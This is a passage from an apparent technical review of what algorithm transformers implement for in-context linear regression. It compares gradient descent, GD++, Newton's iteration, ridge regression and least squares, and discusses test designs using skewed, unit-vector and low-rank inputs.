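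In classical experimental design, the obstacle is measurement noise, and for nested models a T-optimal design maximises the power of the likelihood ratio test against small departures. A trained network has no measurement noise, since it gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. But it only approximates its target, and the approximation may get worse as prompts move away from the training distribution. Maximising disagreement without restriction would favour enormous inputs, on which the network may resemble none of the candidates. A useful test distribution therefore has to separate the candidates by more than the network's approximation error while staying close enough to the training distribution for the comparison to be informative.

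### Matching linear attention to one gradient step

The matching experiment of von Oswald and colleagues follows several of these precautions. They trained a single attention layer without softmax on their usual noiseless prompts and compared it with a control layer whose hand-set weights perform one gradient step from zero. They chose the control's step size by a line search for the lowest loss on 10,000 training tasks, without using the trained layer's predictions.

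On 10,000 further tasks, they compared the predictions and the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query, which for a linear predictor are its weights. They reported the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the derivatives, which together capture differences in direction and size. Agreement was excellent over a wide range of settings.

Least squares could not have produced the same match. On these prompts, with 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the best single gradient step leaves about half of the label variance unexplained, whereas least squares explains all of it. This difference is large enough to tell the two predictors apart without skewed inputs.

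Von Oswald and colleagues also recognised that different algorithms could produce similar outputs, so they examined the weights. After correcting for an arbitrary rescaling, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both. They then tested rescaled inputs with the step size held fixed.

Theory explains why the match is so good. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that for isotropic Gaussian inputs and the prior $N(0, I)$, the one-layer linear attention network with the lowest training loss performs exactly one gradient step from zero. Their formula for the step size simplifies to

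$$\eta = \frac{1}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

Mahankali and colleagues show that minimizing the training loss moves the layer toward the ridge predictor, but that the layer cannot compute that predictor exactly. Ridge regression needs the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$, and the layer can only compute a much simpler function of the inputs. One gradient step is the closest it can come. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what training produces in this architecture, but weak evidence about networks that can represent more of the candidates.

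By contrast, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) concludes that a transformer with linear self-attention, trained on a simple linear regression task, mainly learns the closed-form solution and not the steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent approximates the division that the closed form performs, so predictions can distinguish the two accounts only where the approximation error is still large enough to detect.

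The comparison by von Oswald and colleagues becomes less strict with more layers. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent, so the paper introduces a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step by the matrix $I - \gamma \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. For small positive $\gamma$ this changes a singular value $s$ into $s(1 - \gamma s^2)$, which shrinks large singular values proportionally more and so makes the values more equal. To match a five-layer network, they had to tune a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and the alignment was then almost perfect. But the resulting shrinkage factor is a polynomial in $s^2$ with ten adjustable parameters, which can also come close to the ridge or least-squares factor over the limited range of singular values in ordinary prompts.

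## Skewed and sparse inputs

Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction of the input space. The direction with the most variance limits that step size, so directions with much less variance need many steps to converge. On skewed inputs, where some directions have far more variance than others, a few steps of gradient descent therefore stop well short of the least-squares solution. Newton's iteration needs only slightly more steps on skewed inputs than on isotropic ones, and ridge regression has a closed form, so it needs no iteration.

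Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of $X^\top X$ and $s_{\max}$ the largest singular value of $X$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta = 1/s_{\max}^2$ leaves a fraction $(1 - 1/\kappa)^k$ of the weakest coefficient missing after $k$ steps. Newton's iteration with starting scale $\alpha = 1/s_{\max}^4$ leaves a fraction $(1 - 1/\kappa^2)^{2^j}$ missing after $j$ iterations. The table gives the number of steps each method needs to reduce this fraction to 1%.

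| Condition number | Gradient descent steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 9 |
| 100 | 459 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 4,603 | 23 |

Making the inputs ten times more skewed multiplies the number of gradient descent steps by ten but adds only about seven Newton iterations. Label noise weakens this contrast because a ridge penalty $\lambda$ suppresses directions with $s^2$ well below $\lambda$, so gradient descent can match ridge without fitting them. Skewed inputs are therefore most informative when there is little or no noise.

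Experimenters have used skewed inputs in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some train a network on isotropic prompts and test it on skewed ones to see how the rule it learned extends to other data. Others also train on skewed inputs, so the network can adapt to them. How to interpret a good result then depends on whether every training prompt had the same skew.

### Networks trained on isotropic inputs

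Garg and colleagues tested their network, trained on isotropic inputs, on Gaussian inputs whose covariance had randomly oriented eigenvectors and an $i$-th eigenvalue proportional to $1/i^2$. They kept the average squared length of an input at its training value of 20, so the eigenvalues ran from 12.5 down to 0.03, a condition number of 400. Over the first 10 examples, the network's error fell as sharply as least squares' error. It then levelled off, whereas least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples.

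The agreement over the first 10 examples rules out a single gradient step. With 10 examples, the best step size on isotropic prompts is 1/31. On the skewed prompts, that step overshoots so far in the strongest direction that its expected error is 8.7, where always predicting zero gives 1. Refitting the step size to the skewed prompts lowers the error to 0.43, but least squares has an error of roughly 0.08.

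Taking more steps of a fixed size does not help. On isotropic prompts with 40 examples, gradient descent converges fastest with a step size of about 0.017. On the skewed prompts, each such step multiplies the error in the strongest direction by about −7, so the predictions diverge unless the step size is less than about a quarter as large. Newton's iteration has the same problem if its starting scale is fixed in advance, but not if the scale is computed from each prompt's largest eigenvalue.

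The plateau rules out exact least squares, and therefore also Newton's iteration run to convergence and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, but it doesn't show which method the network uses instead. A plateau could arise because the network runs an iterative method that stops before it has finished fitting the weak directions, or because it approximates least squares well only on familiar inputs. Garg and colleagues also found that larger networks had considerably lower error on skewed prompts, even where their error on ordinary prompts barely changed. We would expect this under either explanation, since a larger network could run more steps or approximate least squares over a wider range.

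For a single attention layer without softmax, theory gives an exact answer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow on the training loss, from a suitable starting point, reaches a global minimum. If the training inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and the training prompts have $N$ examples, the trained layer's prediction from $n$ examples is

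$$\hat y_{n+1} = x_{n+1}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\right), \qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I .$$

This is one gradient step multiplied by a fixed matrix, which is called preconditioned gradient descent. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ corrects for unequal input variances, but it is learned in training and does not change with the examples in the prompt. If the test inputs have covariance $\Lambda'$ and all prompts are long, the layer's implied weight vector is close to $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$, which equals $w$ only if the training and test covariances are equal. A layer trained on isotropic inputs and tested on the $1/i^2$ spectrum would produce 12.5 times the correct coefficient in the strongest direction and 3% of it in the weakest.

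The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues did far better than that, so its correction for input variance must depend at least partly on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found the same in networks with the GPT-2 architecture, which they trained on isotropic inputs in 20 dimensions. They tested the networks on diagonal covariances with entries drawn from an exponential distribution of mean 1, then multiplied the covariance by 4 and by 9. The networks succeeded at the original scale and failed at the two larger ones. Multiplying the covariance by 9 triples the length of every input without making the inputs more skewed, so those failures are evidence about input size, and only the test at the original scale isolates the effect of skew.

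### The same skew in every training prompt

When all training prompts share one covariance, the network can learn the correction once and apply it to every prompt. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues independently derived the same optimum for one layer. They also trained a three-layer linear attention network on 20 examples in 5 dimensions, with input eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The loss fell almost to zero, and the matrix each layer applied to its gradient step converged to a multiple of the inverse input covariance, whereas plain gradient descent would use a multiple of the identity.

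That experiment is less demanding than one would expect from its condition number of 16. Ahn and colleagues drew the weight vector from $N(0, \Sigma^{-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance. The substitution $\bar x = \Sigma^{-1/2}x$, $\bar w = \Sigma^{1/2} w$ then turns every prompt into an isotropic one with the same labels. A network that can apply one fixed linear map to its inputs is therefore left with the standard isotropic problem, where the same predictors coincide as before.

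With an isotropic prior over tasks, the problem stays skewed, but by another coincidence the term $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/N$ in the formula for $\Gamma$ acts much like a ridge penalty. Ahn and colleagues describe it as a regulariser that grows when examples are few or the inputs vary a lot. A single layer trained on the $1/i^2$ spectrum with 40 examples per prompt keeps 94% of the strongest coefficient and 6% of the weakest on long test prompts. These are nearly the factors of ridge regression with a penalty of 20 on 40 examples. The labels contain no noise, so the Bayes predictor is least squares, and the apparent ridge penalty comes entirely from the layer's inability to adapt its correction to the prompt. An experimenter who fitted $\lambda$ to the network's outputs could mistake the network for a ridge predictor.

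Softmax attention seems to behave similarly. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains a two-head softmax layer on skewed inputs in 5 dimensions with 40 examples, and conjectures that it learns nearly the same fixed correction as linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that softmax and linear attention trained on skewed inputs both approach the Bayes-optimal predictor, and that their training trajectories grow closer as prompts lengthen. Skew made training harder but did not change this result. Training with a fixed covariance is therefore a poor way to separate gradient descent from the other predictors, because a network can remove the skew before taking any gradient steps.

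### A new skew in every training prompt

A fixed correction fails if the covariance changes from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a single linear attention layer trained on diagonal covariances with independent random entries. When the entries are exponential with mean 1 and all prompts are long, the trained layer multiplies the true coefficient in a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/3$. On average, its prediction is a third of the correct label. The same formula gives an expected squared error of a third of the label variance, however many examples the layer receives. This error occurs on new prompts from the training distribution, so it is a limitation of the architecture.

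Their GPT-2 networks trained on random covariances did better than those trained on isotropic inputs when the test inputs had high variance, but they still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. Depth or nonlinearity evidently lets a network adjust to the covariance of the current prompt, at least within a certain range.

Depth alone lets a model adjust to the input covariance only in a limited way. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) rotates this covariance at random for each prompt and studies a linear attention model whose layers update the labels but leave the inputs unchanged. It reports that with $L$ layers, the model outputs a polynomial of degree at most $L$ in the sample covariance. By a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials, if the squared singular values can lie anywhere in a range with condition number 100, every polynomial of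 degree 12 makes some coefficient at least 18% too small or too large. The same bound applies to 12 steps of gradient descent, even if each step size is chosen optimally.

This limit is much less visible on isotropic inputs. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) trained deep linear attention on isotropic prompts in 32 dimensions and found that $L$ steps of gradient descent, with the best learning rate for each depth and prompt length, predicted the final loss well. Extra depth helped most when the number of examples was close to the number of dimensions, where even isotropic prompts are badly conditioned.

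### The layer-by-layer evidence for Newton's iteration

Fu and colleagues used this kind of prompt to argue against gradient descent, though most of their experiments use the same isotropic prompts and 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the trained network and retrained only the final linear readout on that layer's hidden states. They then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient descent steps that best matched each layer.

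The predictions improved from layer to layer. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially computed least squares. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, two standard methods that use limited information about curvature, also converged more slowly than the network. Full BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature as it runs, matched the layers at a steady rate, as Newton's iteration did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method".

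As a control, they trained an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, in the same way. Its error was close to that of Newton's method after five iterations, which is far from convergence, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. Training on these prompts and fitting readouts therefore does not automatically produce the pattern. Still, each readout is trained, so it may extract a prediction that the network never forms at that layer.

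For the ill-conditioned experiment, Fu and colleagues gave half the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. They chose new random axes for every prompt, so no fixed correction for the unequal variances would work. Training and test prompts both came from this distribution. The network's performance closely matched that of 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on isotropic prompts, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

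These prompts are harder than a condition number of 100 suggests. With 40 examples, random matrix theory predicts that the larger half of the squared singular values lies between about 1,000 and 9,000, and the smaller half between about 5 and 75. The condition number of $X^\top X$ is therefore around 1,700, so 2,000 gradient descent steps are unsurprising. Isotropic prompts with exactly 20 examples in 20 dimensions typically have a condition number of several thousand. The isotropic experiment therefore already contained badly conditioned prompts, which probably explains why 21 Newton iterations match the network in both experiments.

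The eigenvalues and queries also make the test less strict than it could be. When queries come from the same distribution as the examples, the weak half contributes only 1/101 of the label variance. A predictor that fitted the strong half perfectly and ignored the weak half would have a relative error of about 1%, so the whole contrast lies below that level. Isotropic queries would raise that predictor's error to 50%.

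A covariance with only two distinct eigenvalues also favours gradient descent with unequal steps. In the limit of many examples, two steps would solve the problem exactly, one matched to the variance of 100 and the other to the variance of 1. With 40 examples, the squared singular values are too spread out for this to work, but scattering the eigenvalues over the whole range would rule out this two-step solution at every prompt length. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) defines a suitable class of problems, consisting of all noiseless regression instances whose covariance eigenvalues lie between two bounds. A network could be trained on one distribution of eigenvalues within those bounds and tested on another.

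### Why speed does not identify the algorithm

The results of Fu and colleagues rule out plain gradient descent with a realistic number of steps, but not GD++, the variant of von Oswald and colleagues that also transforms the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ with suitable settings converges at the same rate as Newton's iteration. They offer this as a plausible explanation of what Fu and colleagues observed.

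A worked example shows where the speed comes from. Scale the inputs so that the largest singular value is 1, and choose $\gamma = 1/3$ in the GD++ transformation $s(1-\gamma s^2)$. After correcting for the overall loss of length, each layer maps

$$s \;\mapsto\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,(3 - s^2).$$

Each layer keeps the largest singular value at 1 and increases small ones by nearly half. Over eight layers, the condition number falls from 100 to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. The query goes through the same transformation as the examples, so the correct label does not change. After the eighth layer, a single gradient step recovers all but 0.3% of the weakest coefficient. Starting from a condition number of 1,000 takes only three more layers. The procedure computes its correction from the prompt, so unlike a fixed preconditioner, it also works when the axes change with every prompt.

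GD++ avoids the limit on polynomial degree by changing the inputs. Each transformation can triple the degree of the polynomial in $X^\top X$, whereas a plain gradient step adds one to it and a Newton iteration roughly doubles it. The map in the example is a form of Newton–Schulz iteration, a standard method for making the singular values of a matrix equal. "Modified gradient descent" and "second-order method" are therefore largely two names for the same procedure. Fu and colleagues cite the theorem as support for their own claim.

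Ahn and colleagues provide evidence that training can find such solutions. They proved that the loss of a multi-layer linear attention network has critical points (where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily small) that combine a fixed preconditioner with a GD++ transformation of the inputs. In their experiments with three layers, 10 examples and 5 dimensions, the trained weights approached this form and the loss approached zero. The gradient steps were larger in later layers, as expected if earlier layers had improved the conditioning. The theorem does not show that these points are global minima, and all training prompts in each run had the same covariance.

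The constructions proposed for Newton's iteration do not fit the observed pace either. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ iterations with $k + 8$ layers, which would allow a 12-layer network only four, but their trained network matches 21 iterations. At three iterations per layer, each layer raises the remaining error in each direction to the eighth power, while a layer in the construction only squares it. The construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs two linear attention layers for a single iteration. The paper also describes a family of faster iterations in which the iteration of order $m$ raises the error to the $m$-th power, so one iteration of order eight would equal three of Newton's. Newton's iteration is best treated here as a measure of how quickly the predictions improve,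 and several different computations could improve them at that speed.

The table shows which predictors each design can separate, assuming noiseless labels and enough examples.

| Predictor | Isotropic in training, skewed at test | Same skew throughout | New skew in every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few steps of plain gradient descent | large error | large error | large error |
| Few steps with a fixed preconditioner | large error | small error | large error |
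| GD++ with enough layers | small error if the strongest direction stays within the training range | small error | small error |
| Least squares or converged Newton | no error | no error | no error |

### Solutions that use division

All the iterative methods above approximate a matrix inverse by multiplying and adding. Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which divides a hidden state by its standard deviation and can therefore be used to divide one quantity by another. Akyürek and colleagues used this to construct a Sherman–Morrison update, which exactly updates a ridge regression solution to include one more example. Computing the full solution this way takes one step per example, regardless of the condition number.

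Two constructions from 2026 compute a complete closed-form solution for regression with one input variable and an intercept. For a query $u$, the least-squares prediction is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $C$ is their covariance and $V$ is the variance of the inputs. The network has two layers, two heads and hidden states of only four numbers. The first layer computes the averages and subtracts them. The second computes $C$ and $V$, and layer normalisation divides one by the other.

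In the version in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, the query is included in the averages and slightly distorts them, so the formula holds only for long prompts. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* removes this restriction with a mask that excludes the query from the sums. Both papers trained small networks to match the least-squares prediction itself, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They report that the networks mostly used the construction in the earlier paper and used it more completely in the later one.

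These networks have only one input variable, so they cannot show how a transformer handles skew across directions. They do show that training can find a solution that uses division, so limits based on polynomial degree need not apply to standard transformers. Giannou and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on linear regression performed significantly differently with and without layer normalisation. Inverting a matrix in 20 dimensions takes much more than one division, and nobody has yet shown that a trained network uses division to do it.

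### Unit-vector inputs

Sparse inputs offer a simpler way to compare predictors. They differ from "sparse linear regression", which in this literature usually means that most entries of the weight vector are zero. For example, Garg and colleagues trained on tasks with three nonzero weights out of 20, and *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) also uses sparse weights. Both studies use dense Gaussian inputs.

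Suppose instead that every input is a unit coordinate vector, with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. If $n_j$ of the examples use coordinate $j$, then $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries $n_j$, and the least-squares coefficient for coordinate $j$ is the average of its labels. Each estimator multiplies that average by its shrinkage factor at $s^2 = n_j$, so the experimenter can measure the factor separately for each coordinate. If all labels equal 1, the prediction for a query on coordinate $j$ equals the shrinkage factor.

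A prompt of 15 examples can include coordinates that occur once, twice, four times and eight times. The table gives the predictions when all labels are 1.

| Predictor | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Ten gradient steps, η = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
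| Three Newton iterations, α = 1/64 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

One gradient step gives a straight line in $n$, while ridge regression rises quickly and then flattens. Ten steps of size 0.1 are harder to distinguish from ridge, because their total length of 1 equals $1/\lambda$, the choice at which slow gradient descent most resembles ridge. The two still differ by 0.23 at two examples.

Refitting the penalty does not remove the difference. A ridge predictor with $\lambda = 0.54$ matches the ten-step value of 0.65 at one example, but at two, four and eight examples it gives 0.79, 0.88 and 0.94, where gradient descent gives 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00. For ridge regression, the ratio $g/(1-g)$ equals $n/\lambda$, so it must double whenever the number of examples doubles, which can be checked without knowing $\lambda$. The network must have been trained with label noise, because otherwise the Bayes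 predictor is least squares and every factor should be 1.

The same prompt also allows two controls. A query on a coordinate that no example used should give a prediction of zero. Changing the labels on one coordinate should leave the predictions on the others unchanged. Every predictor in the table satisfies both, so a network that violates either is computing something else on these inputs, and its apparent shrinkage factors should not be interpreted.

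None of the studies discussed here tested a transformer on unit-vector inputs. The closest case is the early part of Garg and colleagues' training curriculum, where 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero, but those 5 had Gaussian values.

The main risk is that unit vectors are very unlike Gaussian training inputs, which are almost never repeated or exactly orthogonal and are much longer. About one Gaussian input in 570 has length 1 or less in 8 dimensions, and about two in ten billion in 20 dimensions. Multiplying the unit vectors by $\sqrt d$ restores the typical length but also multiplies $s^2$ by $d$. In 8 dimensions with $\lambda = 0.25$, ridge regression would then keep 97% of a coefficient after one example, and would be hard to tell from least squares. Matching the ridge values in the table would require training the network with a noise variance of 8, as large as the variance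 of the noiseless labels.

The same measurement works with less artificial prompts. The experimenter can choose the singular values, draw the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ at random, and build the inputs as $X = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$. These inputs are dense and do not repeat. Dividing the network's prediction for a query along $v_i$ by the least-squares coefficient $c_i$ again gives the shrinkage factor at $s_i$. If the singular values stay within the range that isotropic training prompts produce, the test can measure the shape of the shrinkage curve without taking the network far from its training data.

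## Fewer examples than dimensions, and priors that are not Gaussian

A prompt with fewer examples than dimensions leaves some directions of the input space unobserved. If a weight vector $w$ fits the examples exactly, so does $w + u$ for any $u$ orthogonal to all the example inputs, because adding $u$ changes none of the fitted labels. The examples can't distinguish between these vectors, so the choice depends on the predictor's assumptions. Short prompts can therefore reveal which prior a network has learned, but only if the candidate predictors have different priors.

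### Staying in the span of the examples

Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all resolve the ambiguity in the same way. Each returns a weighted sum of the example inputs, $\hat w = X^\top a$, with one coefficient per example:

$$a_{\mathrm{LS}} = (XX^\top)^{+} y, \qquad a_\lambda = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad a_k = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (I - \eta XX^\top)^j y .$$

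The ridge formula follows from the identity $X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I) = (X^\top X + \lambda I)X^\top$. The gradient descent formula holds because every step adds $X^\top$ times a vector of residuals. Newton's iteration has the same property, since its approximate inverse is a polynomial in $X^\top X$. The prediction for a query $x$ is then

$$\hat w^\top x = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i \langle x_i, x\rangle,$$

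which is zero whenever $x$ is orthogonal to every example input, whatever the values of $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $k$.

The Bayes predictor for an isotropic Gaussian prior is a ridge predictor, so it also gives zero for queries orthogonal to the examples. The examples carry no information about the unobserved directions, so the posterior there is still the prior, which has mean zero. All the candidates therefore agree exactly on orthogonal queries. Inside the span of the examples, they differ only in their shrinkage factors.

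Garg and colleagues ran this test on their 20-dimensional network, drawing each query from the subspace orthogonal to the example inputs. The error was close to 1, the value for always predicting zero. Because the true label of such a query is independent of the prompt and has mean zero, the normalised error equals $1 + \mathbb{E}[f^2]/d$, where $f$ is the network's prediction. An error near 1 therefore means that the predictions were near zero. Averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs would give an error of roughly 1.2 to 1.3. Gradient descent from a large enough nonzero starting point would also give an error clearly above 1, since no step changes the starting weights along unobserved directions. The result is evidence against both methods, but it does not help rank the main candidates.

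The opposite choice, a query that copies one of the example inputs, is more informative. Garg and colleagues tested this with 10 examples, and the network's error was 0.001. Least squares fits all 10 labels exactly, so its error is zero. One gradient step has an expected error of about 0.20, even with the step size tuned for this test, and ridge regression reaches an error of 0.001 at a penalty of about 0.5. If the network treats the repeated input as an ordinary query, the result rules out a single gradient step and any large ridge penalty. But the network might instead find the matching input and copy its label, which attention layers do easily.

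The span argument also gives a lower bound on the error. For isotropic inputs, the part of any fixed $w$ outside the span of $n$ examples has, on average, a fraction $1 - n/d$ of the squared length of $w$. An estimator confined to the span cannot recover that part, so its expected error is at least $1 - n/d$ of the label variance. With noiseless labels, least squares reaches this bound, which is half the label variance for 10 examples in 20 dimensions.

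The error depends on how many directions the examples cover. Garg and colleagues also drew all inputs, including the query, from a random 10-dimensional subspace, so that 10 examples covered every direction a query could take. This lowered the error at 10 examples from about 0.5 to 0.036, and the error fell to 0.0014 at 20 examples.

### Network depth and the closest match

In 8 dimensions without noise, the best single gradient step for each prompt length disagrees with least squares by

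$$\frac{n(n+1)}{d(n+d+1)}$$

per dimension when $n < d$. This is 0.025 at one example and 0.44 at seven, with an average of 0.21 over lengths one to seven. Short prompts can therefore tell a gradient step from least squares easily, especially when $n$ is just below $d$.

Akyürek and colleagues compared networks of different depths on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. They trained on noiseless prompts, chose the best hidden size and number of heads at each depth, and averaged the squared difference between the network's predictions and each algorithm's over all these prompt lengths. Networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Varying the hidden size in a 16-dimensional problem produced a similar progression.

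A ranking like this depends on which candidates are compared. None of the paper's reference predictors takes several full-batch gradient steps. Suppose a network computes exactly three gradient steps with $\eta = 0.06$ on a four-example prompt whose squared singular values are 2, 5, 9 and 16. The table gives the network's disagreement with three candidates, without noise and with $\tau = 1$.

| Candidate | Shrinkage factors | Disagreement with three gradient steps |
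|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 1/13 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.69, 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 2 | 0.50, 0.71, 0.82, 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Least squares | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.59 |

By this ranking, the network would count as a ridge predictor, although it runs plain gradient descent. Any solver that has fitted the strong directions but not fully fitted the weak ones has shrinkage factors of roughly this shape. Networks in the "ridge" range of two to four layers may therefore be running an iterative least-squares method that has not converged.

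A ridge-like result in this experiment also cannot be Bayesian shrinkage, because the labels had no noise. The fitted penalty reflects limits on what the smaller networks could compute. Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent appears in small networks because it is the best approximation to the Bayes predictor within their capacity. Mahankali and colleagues prove this for one layer of linear attention. It remains a conjecture for the two-to-four-layer networks, which have softmax attention and feed-forward layers.

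The depth experiment shows that shallow networks differ measurably from least squares and that the difference disappears with depth. The deepest networks match least squares closely in absolute terms, which is much stronger evidence than least squares ranking first among the predictors compared.

### Gaussian priors with unequal variances

Changing the prior makes the Bayes predictor leave the span. For $w \sim N(0, \Sigma)$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayes predictor is generalised ridge regression, the version with a matrix in place of $\lambda$. Substituting $w = \Sigma^{1/2} v$ turns it into ordinary ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ on the inputs $X\Sigma^{1/2}$, and transforming the answer back gives

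$$\hat w = \Sigma X^\top \left(X \Sigma X^\top + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y .$$

This estimate minimises $\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\, w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$, which penalises weights with a small prior variance more heavily. As the noise goes to zero, the estimate approaches the exact fit with the smallest $w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$, whereas least squares gives the one with the smallest $w^\top w$. The estimate lies in the span of the vectors $\Sigma x_i$, so the prediction can be nonzero even for a query orthogonal to every $x_i$.

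Take two dimensions, prior variances of 9 and 1, and a single noiseless example with input $(1, 1)$ and label 2. The example fixes the sum of the two weights at 2. Least squares splits the sum equally, into $(1, 1)$. The Bayes predictor gives most of it to the more variable weight:

$$\hat w = \frac{\Sigma x\, y}{x^\top \Sigma x} = \frac{2}{10}\,(9, 1) = (1.8,\ 0.2).$$

For the query $(1, -1)$, which is orthogonal to the example, the Bayes prediction is 1.6. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero predict 0 for every setting of their parameters, so refitting them cannot make them match the Bayes prediction. The label of this query has variance 10 before the example is observed. Observing the example reduces the Bayes predictor's expected squared error to 3.6, but the error of the other two predictors stays at 10 because they still predict 0.

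Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on such a prior in 20 dimensions, with variances proportional to $1/i^2$, so that the first direction accounts for 63% of the total variance. The network's errors followed those of the generalised ridge predictor very closely, and its implied weights were nearly identical to that predictor's at all prompt lengths. These results rule out least squares, ordinary ridge regression and plain gradient descent from zero.

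The result does not rule out gradient descent in general. Every training prompt had the same $\Sigma$, so a network could learn the transformation by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ once and then run gradient steps on the transformed problem, as it can with a fixed input covariance. Those steps stay in the span of the vectors $\Sigma x_i$ and converge to the zero-noise limit of generalised ridge regression.

An extreme case is a prior whose covariance has rank $r$ far below $d$. If $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix with orthonormal columns and $w = Uv$ with $v \sim N(0, \Lambda)$, the posterior mean is

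$$\hat w = U\left((XU)^\top XU + \sigma^2 \Lambda^{-1}\right)^{-1} (XU)^\top y,$$

a regression with $r$ unknowns instead of $d$. Lu and Yu (2025), in *Transformer learns the cross-task prior and regularization for in-context learning*, studied this problem with 50 examples in 100 dimensions and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Their linear transformer outputs the weight vector itself. They compared it with ridge regression tuned separately for each prompt, with a two-stage method that first estimates the prior from all the training prompts, and with the exact posterior mean.

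The transformer was far better than ordinary ridge regression, slightly better than the two-stage method, and close to the posterior mean when trained on enough prompts. Lu and Yu recovered the prior mean by averaging the transformer's outputs over new prompts. After they corrected for noise, the covariance of the outputs had exactly $r$ dominant eigenvalues. All the methods got much worse as $r$ approached the number of examples, including the posterior mean, which uses the true prior.

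Beating ordinary ridge regression is a weak test here. With isotropic inputs and a zero-mean prior, ridge misses at least half of the squared length of $w$ on average, because 50 examples span only half of the space. If $r = 2$ and both variances are 1, ridge's typical error in $w$ is at least about 1, compared with about 0.002 for the posterior mean. The two-stage method is a more demanding comparison because it also uses the prior.

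Lu and Yu attribute the learned prior to minimising error over many prompts. However, their training loss is the squared error on the same examples that the network receives, and minimum-norm least squares already reduces it to zero when $n < d$. The loss alone therefore cannot explain why the network learned the prior, so the architecture or the optimisation must have contributed. The usual argument that training leads to the posterior mean does not apply to this loss.

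A low-rank prior also allows a test with long prompts. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), the best linear attention model for tasks from a single subspace learns to project onto that subspace. If a test task lies at an angle $\theta$ to the subspace, the projection loses a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the task vector's squared length, however many examples the prompt contains. Ordinary ridge regression recovers such a task given enough examples. The Bayes predictor for the low-rank prior fails as the projection does, because its prior gives zero probability to tasks outside the subspace. Rotating the test tasks out of the subspace therefore separates a network that has learned the subspace from an ordinary ridge predictor, but cannot show whether the network uses gradient steps or exact inference.

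### Sparse weights

With a non-Gaussian prior, a fixed linear correction is no longer possible. Suppose that exactly one of two weights is nonzero, with equal probability for each, and that its value comes from $N(0, 1)$. The prior has mean zero and equal variances, so the linear predictor with the smallest expected error is still ridge regression, or least squares if there is no noise, but the posterior mean is different. A noiseless example with input $(2, 1)$ and label 2 leaves two possibilities, $w = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 2)$. The first has posterior probability 0.69, since a weight of 1 is more likely under the prior than a weight of 2. Averaging gives $\hat w = (0.69, 0.62)$, which predicts −0.54 for the orthogonal query $(1, -2)$, whereas ridge regression predicts 0.

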